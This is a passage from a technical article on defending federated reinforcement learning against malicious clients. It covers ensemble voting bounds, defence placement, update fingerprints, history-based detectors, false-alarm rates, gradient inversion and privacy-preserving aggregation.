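The guarantee applies to one decision in one state, and only ensures that the ensemble acts as it would have without the attack, even if that action is bad. It also doesn't directly limit the loss of return over a whole run. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a vote too close for the guarantee to hold, fewer than 1% of 500-step runs avoid such a vote. The loss from one wrong action depends on the task, since a policy balancing a pole may recover from a wrong push, but a robot that drives into a wall may not.

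A robot can apply the same arithmetic while the system is running. If the vote is 5–0 and at most two clients are malicious, at least three of the votes come from groups without an attacker, so the same action would have won without the attack. The robot could stop or ask for help whenever the vote is too close.

For continuous actions, let G be the number of groups and w the largest distance between any one policy's action and the ensemble's action before the attack. If m is less than G/2, the attack can move the ensemble's action by at most

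$$\frac{2w(G-m)}{G-2m}$$

This follows from the same property of geometric medians that Cao and Lai use for MMPG. With five groups, the limit is 2.7w for one malicious client and 6w for two. This limit is loose when the action is a single number, as in InvertedPendulum, because the median can't move further than w if three of the five policies are sound. In either case, the guarantee is useful only if the policies choose similar actions. If some groups learn to pass a pillar on the left and others on the right, w is large.

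Fang and colleagues point out that an honest client that unintentionally behaves like an attacker also counts towards the number of bad clients the guarantee covers. With five groups, a unanimous vote is sure to withstand only two such clients, so one broken robot and one robot with a faulty reward sensor would already reach the limit.

### What the vote costs

Each policy learns from only one group's experience. According to FedPG-BR's theorem, if all clients are honest, each client in a group of six needs about 2.9 times as many trajectories as it would in a group of 30 to reach the same accuracy. The tests don't fully show this disadvantage because CartPole and InvertedPendulum have a maximum return, which the smaller groups also reached.

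More groups would strengthen the guarantee but give each policy less experience to learn from. Fifteen pairs of clients could withstand seven attackers if the vote were unanimous, but each policy would learn from two clients, which is too few for a robust rule to help.

Training requires little extra work from the clients, since each belongs to one group and computes one update per round. But with FedPG-BR, the server has to gather its own trajectories for every policy, so five groups require five times as many as one.

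After training, every client has to store and run all the policies. This is easy with the CartPole network, which has two hidden layers of 16 units. A drone that processes camera images might not have enough memory or battery power to run five large networks for every decision.

### Choosing which clients to protect

An operator can also try to prevent attackers from taking over clients, for example by securing the devices. If the budget can't cover every client, the operator has to choose which ones to protect. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) treats this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In the paper's method, FRL-CDPS, the operator commits to a protection plan within a fixed budget. The attacker then gathers imperfect information about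 which clients are protected, updates its beliefs and picks the most rewarding targets. Protection may fail.

A small example shows why the attacker's beliefs matter. Suppose taking over client A would reduce the system's return by 10 units, client B by 8 and client C by 3. The operator can protect one client, and protection stops 80% of attacks. If the attacker can see which client is protected, the operator should protect A. The attacker then attacks B, and the loss is 8 units.

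If the operator instead protects A with probability 0.58 and B otherwise, and the attacker knows only these odds, the expected loss is about 5.3 whether it attacks A or B. If the attacker can scan A with a test that is right 80% of the time, and the scan shows no protection, the probability that A is protected falls from 58% to 26% and the expected loss from attacking A rises to 7.9. Keeping the choice secret can therefore reduce the expected loss almost as much as the protection itself does.

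Real systems have far more combinations. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 clients out of 100. Ambreth and colleagues show that the operator's problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They search all permitted choices in small systems and a random sample of candidates in larger ones. They predict the attacker's response with an approximation that always finds an attack at least half as rewarding as the best one, so the operator could underestimate the attacker's best result by up to a factor of two.

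In experiments on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, FRL-CDPS consistently did better than protecting clients at random. It also beat UCB and Thompson sampling, two methods that learn from experience which choices work best. Both usually assume that the odds of success stay fixed, which may explain why they did worse against an attacker that changes its targets.

FRL-CDPS also worked well alongside two server-side defences, FLTG and FedGreed. Protecting clients reduces the number of malicious updates that reach the server, and the server's rule then limits the harm from the rest. The same approach could strengthen an ensemble. If clients are split into five groups of six, reliably protecting 12 of them, four in each of three groups, would guarantee that most groups have an honest majority. However, securing devices only helps against attackers who take over honest clients, not against participants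 who join in order to attack.

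## Fingerprints and the record of each client over time

Small deviations can ruin a policy when a client repeats them, but the repetition also makes them easier to detect. A server that keeps a record of each client can look for errors that don't cancel out over time.

Suppose an honest update differs from the reference vector by random noise of length 1, and an attacker adds the same vector of length 0.3 to such an update every round. In one round, the attacker's update is typically 1.04 from the reference vector, too close to 1 to stand out. Averaged over 100 rounds, an honest client's difference vector has a length of about 0.1, while the attacker's has a length of about 0.32.

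An honest robot in an unusual building also differs from the others in the same way every round. Keeping a record reduces the noise, so this robot stands out as clearly as the attacker.

Storing every update in full would take a lot of memory. With 30 clients, 300 rounds and a million parameters, the server would keep nine billion numbers. It can instead reduce each update to a few features, often called a fingerprint, or keep running totals.

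### Three meanings of "fingerprint"

A fingerprint is a short list of features that the server uses to judge whether to trust an update. *TinyGuard* (2026) uses three measures of the update's length, the relative length of the part belonging to each network layer, and the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of the coordinates. Reversing a gradient leaves the lengths and variance unchanged and only flips the signs of the mean and skewness. These features are therefore little help in detecting a reversed gradient whose coordinates are balanced around zero. SignGuard has the same weakness.

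In privacy research, a fingerprint is a trait that reveals which client sent an update, even if the update no longer carries the client's name. *Fingerprint Attack* (Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, 2023) uses the word in this sense.

A client can also deliberately insert a fingerprint to check the server. El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, consider a dishonest server that sends one client a model built only from that client's own updates. The model memorises the client's data, which makes the data easier to extract. To detect this, the client adds a small secret vector to its update and measures how much of the vector comes back in the server's model. About a twentieth comes back if the server honestly averages 20 clients, compared with all of it if the server uses only this client's update.

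In tests on image classification with five clients, this method detected the dishonest server in the first round on all five datasets. When the server targeted three of seven clients, the method failed on four of the five datasets because averaging diluted each client's mark. The marks protect clients from a bad server, but they don't help a server find bad clients.

### Judging an update by several features

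Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025), in *OptiGradTrust*, combine six features, so that an attacker who disguises one may still give itself away through another:

- How badly an autoencoder reconstructs the update. This is a network that learns to compress and rebuild past honest gradients, so it should do worse on unfamiliar ones.
- The cosine between the update and the server's own gradient, which comes from 1,000 clean examples.
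- The average cosine between the update and the other clients' updates.
- The update's length.
- The share of coordinates that have the same sign as in the server's gradient.
- An estimate of the update's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result.

To estimate the Shapley values, the server puts the clients in a random order and adds their updates to the model one at a time. After each addition, it measures the change in the model's error on the clean examples. It repeats this for 100 random orders and averages each client's effect. A harmful update should get a negative value even if its length and direction look normal.

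A neural network combines the features with the update, and a Q-learning program then gives the client a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. This program is the only part of the system that uses reinforcement learning, since the clients train image classifiers.

Karami and colleagues tested their defence with ten clients, three of them malicious, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and brain scans. With moderately uneven data, its average accuracy over five attacks was 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher than FLTrust's. The attacks were simple, such as reversed gradients and random noise, and none was adapted to the defence. A baseline labelled FLAME had lower accuracy, but the paper's citation for it is to an unrelated system of that name, not the backdoor defence.

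The experiments don't show which parts of the system produced the gain. Karami and colleagues didn't remove features one at a time, and the Q-learning program had little time to learn. It updates every ten rounds and refreshes one of its two networks every 100, but training lasted only 25 to 30 rounds.

They also report that when the server used a fixed cut-off to exclude clients on MNIST, and attackers mislabelled their data, only 27.59% of the clients it flagged were malicious. Since 30% of all clients were malicious, picking clients at random would have done slightly better. In such cases, giving suspected clients partial weight is safer than excluding them, because a wrongly suspected client still contributes something.

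Several of these features would take a lot of computation or be unreliable in reinforcement learning. With ten clients and 100 random orders, the server has to evaluate about 1,000 models per round. If it ran each policy for ten trajectories, it would need 10,000 trajectories per round, twice as many as each client used in an entire CartPole experiment.

Noise would also make it harder to distinguish clients by their average cosine with the others. In the earlier example, with a squared gradient length of S = 1, a one-trajectory variance of V = 100 and B = 10 trajectories per client, two honest updates have an expected cosine of 0.09. If three of ten clients reverse their gradients, the expected average cosine is 0.03 for an honest client and −0.05 for an attacker. With an effective dimension of 25, random variation in this average is about 0.07, nearly as large as the gap of 0.08. Averaging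 each client's record over 25 rounds would reduce that variation to about 0.013, making the gap easy to see.

A brief search turned up no multi-feature fingerprint detector that anyone had tested on federated reinforcement learning.

### Adding up evidence across rounds

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, built a detector, MUD-HoG, around two records for each client. The short history is the average of the client's last three updates, and the long history is the sum of all its updates so far. The server has to store only four vectors per client, however long training lasts. In each round it works through four steps:

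1. It flags a client as reversing its gradients if its short history has a negative cosine with the median short history.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories. In the smaller cluster, it finds the largest gap between the clients' distances from the median of the larger cluster, and flags those beyond the gap as adding noise.
3. It splits the remaining clients' long histories into two clusters. It flags the smaller cluster as targeted attackers, who might, for example, label every 1 as a 7.
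4. Among the rest, it finds the largest gap in the cosines with the median short history. It labels clients below the gap unreliable, meaning that they are honest but have poor data, such as blurred images.

The server excludes attackers but only halves the weight of unreliable clients, because these may have kinds of data that no other client has. It confirms that a client is an attacker only after flagging it in two consecutive rounds.

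Gupta and colleagues tested 40 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. As the share of malicious clients rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, accuracy fell by at most 1.5% under MUD-HoG and by 9% to 13% under the geometric median. When 11 clients were malicious, the server had identified all of them by round 6.

The results don't show how often the server accused honest clients. The paper's precision and recall figures are for classes of images, not clients. Every test included targeted attackers. Without them, false accusations are likely, because splitting the long histories into two clusters always produces a smaller one. Waiting for two consecutive rounds helps little, since a running total changes slowly.

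The short history should also help in reinforcement learning. Averaging a client's gradients over three rounds of ten trajectories is like having 30 trajectories, as long as the policy barely changes between rounds. In the example above, this raises the expected cosine between honest clients from 0.09 to 0.23. If the server had an exact reference vector and the effective dimension were 25, the share of honest clients with a negative cosine to that vector would fall from about 6% to 0.3%.

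The long history is harder to use because it adds up gradients from very different policies, and the early gradients tend to be the longest. Suppose a client sends honest gradients of length 1 for 100 rounds and then reverses gradients of length 0.3 for 50 rounds. Ignoring noise and changes of direction, its total still points in the honest direction and has a length of 85, compared with 115 for an honest client. Gupta and colleagues assume that malicious clients attack in every round and acknowledge that MUD-HoG may miss more strategic attackers.

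Reputation systems keep a single score for each client instead of vectors. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), evaluators test updates on a public benchmark, and each result raises or lowers the client's score. Results count for less as they age, and one noisy result isn't enough to decide whether to trust a client.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the clients began reversing their gradients in round 10. The attackers' scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Some attackers later regained part of their score by sending honest updates for a while. The score is a moving average that puts 90% of the weight on the old value, and according to the paper, this prevents a quick recovery. But if each honest round scores 1, ten of them raise a client from 0.3 to about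 0.76. If a malicious round scores 0, a client that attacks in one round out of ten averages about 0.9, which is within the range of the honest clients in the test.

### A direct test in reinforcement learning

*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, October 2026) tested two defences of this kind on federated reinforcement learning. Its attack used bounded but persistent manipulation to get past single-round filters and ensembles of separate policies.

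The defence tests used the LunarLander ensemble mentioned earlier. It had five groups of six clients, with two malicious clients in each group, and each group ran FedPG-BR. Zheng and Chen set the criteria for success in advance. Over three training runs, both the median and the largest loss of return had to stay below 49.7. The defence also had to keep at least 90% of the normal return when there was no attack.

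One defence, the direction auditor, compares the direction of each update with the coordinate-wise median in every round. The other, the temporal accumulator, adds up evidence for rejecting a client over many rounds.

| Defence | Median loss of return | Largest loss | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR and voting only | 148 | 371 | Not reported | Not reported |
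| With direction auditor | 90 | 154 | 31.5–33.0% | Not reported |
| With temporal accumulator | 38 | 82 | 97.5–98.5% | 22.7–31.8% |

The direction auditor gave malicious clients an average score of 0.586 and honest clients 0.215, but it rejected only about a third of malicious updates. Individual scores can overlap despite the gap between the averages, so a cut-off high enough to avoid rejecting honest updates may also let most malicious ones through. If the server accepts every honest update, rejecting a third of the malicious ones reduces their share of accepted updates only from 33% to 25%.

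The accumulator detected nearly all malicious updates. It met the criterion for the median loss but failed the one for the largest loss. It also failed the test without an attack, where it kept only 88.6% of the normal return, a loss of about 26 points from 229. Some of the remaining damage under attack may therefore have come from the defence itself, which was discarding good experience.

Combining evidence from many rounds can also increase false alarms. If the server had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest client in each round, and rejected any client flagged in the last 30 rounds, it would be rejecting about 26% of honest clients at any time. Zheng and Chen don't say whether this explains their false alarms.

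Three runs are too few for precise comparisons. In one of them, the loss was 154 with the direction auditor and 137 without it, probably by chance. The attack's effects also varied by task and aggregation rule. On CartPole, the FedPG-BR ensemble lost 140 and 192 points in two runs and nothing in the third. On LunarLander with plain averaging and a single policy, the return was 57 points higher with the attack than without it. Zheng and Chen tested the two defences only on LunarLander, so it is unknown how well the defences work on other tasks.

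They conclude that checking updates for consistency over time is not enough, and suggest also monitoring how clients behave in particular states. But the server would then need information about trajectories, which federated learning is supposed to keep private.

### How many rejected clients are honest

An operator who sees a rejection wants to know how likely it is that the client is really bad. This depends on how common bad clients are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. If a fraction α of clients is Byzantine, and the server rejects a fraction d of Byzantine updates and a fraction f of honest ones, the honest share of rejections is

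$$\frac{(1-\alpha)f}{(1-\alpha)f+\alpha d}$$

The table applies this to 30 clients with d = 98% and f = 27%, close to the accumulator's results:

| Attackers | Malicious updates rejected per round | Honest updates rejected per round | Honest share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 36% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 100% |

About a third of the rejected clients are honest when there are ten attackers, and about nine in ten are honest when there is only one. An engineer who inspected every rejected robot would then examine about eight honest ones for each attacker. The server would have to reject fewer than 0.4% of honest updates for nine out of ten rejections to be correct with a single attacker.

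Rejecting so many honest clients may still be worthwhile when there are many attackers. With ten attackers, the server would accept about 15 honest updates and almost no malicious ones. With only one, it would give up about eight honest updates to remove a single malicious one, and a simple median could usually limit the damage with less waste.

If false alarms were independent from round to round, requiring two rejections in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from 27% to about 7%, and detection only from 98% to 96%. Even then, if there were one attacker, 69% of the rejected clients would be honest. And false alarms aren't independent if they come from an unusual environment. For example, the server could reject a robot in every round because it works in the only building with pillars. Zheng and Chen report the overall false-alarm rate but not whether the same clients were falsely rejected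 each time.

### What individual updates reveal

To keep a record of each client, the server must know which client sent each update. Removing the names would prevent this but may not make the clients anonymous. Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko trained a small language model with 20 clients, each with posts on a single topic. In each round, a trusted intermediary removed the names and shuffled the updates.

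They then matched each round's gradients with the next round's, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Over ten rounds, this correctly grouped all the updates by client. With 70 clients, each holding one person's conversations, the matching was less accurate but still far better than chance. Adding noise to the gradients made them harder to link but also slowed training and made the model less accurate.

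Policy gradients from identical environments should be harder to link to individual clients, because the clients differ only by fresh noise in each round. Gradients from clients in different buildings should be easier to link because those clients have lasting differences. These differences could reveal an honest client's identity as well as get it rejected.

Updates can also reveal the experience a client trained on. In *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), He and Anle reconstruct states, actions and rewards from the gradients of a value function. The attacker sees the individual gradients, knows the network and already has 0.3% of the training data. It starts with random guesses for a state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one.

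Matching the gradient isn't enough, because different experiences can produce the same one. For a single step, the gradient is

$$\Big[Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

where Q is the network's estimate of the value of an action. The reward and next state affect only the number in brackets, so a higher reward can offset a less valuable next state. He and Anle therefore also require the state and reward to be plausible and the next state to agree with a learned model of the environment.

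The attack works best on very small batches. On Hopper, the mean squared error of the reconstructed states was about 250 times higher for a batch of ten steps than for a single step, though still small. On Pong, where the states are images, reconstruction often failed for batches of more than three. Noise with a variance of 0.01 cut the share of correctly recovered actions to 10–14%, but also reduced the policy's score on Hopper from about 96 to 35.

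These results don't show that an attacker can recover trajectories from the policy gradients that FedPG-BR compares. Policy gradients come from a different formula, and with 16 CartPole trajectories of up to 500 steps each, one gradient can average over as many as 8,000 steps. Larger batches should improve both privacy and detection because they mix more experience into each gradient and reduce its noise. The privacy risk is greater for clients that send value-function gradients from small batches.

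*Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that malicious servers are not a serious practical threat, because clients can check the model they receive for signs of tampering before they train on it. But this check wouldn't reveal a server that follows the protocol and analyses the gradients it receives.

### Finding attackers without seeing their updates

Secure aggregation protects clients by letting the server learn only the sum of their updates. Suppose three clients want to send 1.0, 0.8 and −9.0 for one parameter. They agree on random masks that add up to zero, such as 5, −12 and 7, and send 6.0, −11.2 and −2.0. The server gets the correct sum, −7.2, but can't tell that the extreme value came from the third client. Real systems use much larger masks.

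This prevents the server from using Krum, a median, FedPG-BR or any fingerprint in the usual way, since they all need individual updates. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) describes a trade-off between privacy, which requires hiding what clients send, and detection, which requires learning more about it.

One solution is to divide the information between two servers. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked gradients and the other holds the masks. The server with the masks also receives each gradient's length and its cosine similarity to a reference gradient, and uses them to compute weights like FLTrust's. The servers then produce the weighted average without either seeing an individual gradient. But they could recover every gradient if they colluded, and the server with the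 masks still learns the length and cosine similarity of each client's gradient in every round.

Other methods compute on encrypted data. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, which computes similarities between encrypted updates and uses them to weight the clients. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adapts nearest neighbour mixing to private computation and accounts for clients that collude to learn other clients' data.

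A server can instead test groups of clients. FedGT, an earlier method by Xhemrishi and colleagues, places clients in overlapping groups and reveals only each group's combined update. They illustrate it with five clients in three groups:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 5 |

If there is one attacker and the tests are accurate, the set of groups that do badly identifies it. If only group A does badly, the attacker is client 3. If A and C do badly, it is client 1, and if all three do badly, it is client 4. With two attackers the result can be ambiguous, because clients 1 and 2 together would also make all three groups do badly.

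The server can't work out any single update from these sums, but it can subtract group B's sum from group C's to get the exact difference between the updates of clients 1 and 2.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested group methods on image classification with 15 clients, one to seven of them attackers. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the server flags exactly the right clients and falls with missed attackers and false alarms. On CIFAR-10, with similar data at every client and tests in all 20 rounds, FedGT scored at least 0.96. With uneven data it scored 0.42 to 0.70, and a method that compares groups within and across rounds scored 0.72 to 0.88. A cosine method that could see every individual update scored only 0.38 to 0.74 on uneven data, so differences between honest clients made detection difficult even without privacy protection.

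In reinforcement learning, the server would also need its own environment and many trajectories per group, because noise could make a group with no malicious or faulty clients look bad.

Testing in several rounds improved detection but may weaken privacy. Near the end of training, a client's model barely changes from one round to the next. In the example with five clients, each round gives the server three sums for five unknown models. If the server regroups the clients in the next round, it has six sums, which can be enough to work out every client's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues do not determine how to choose groups that prevent this.
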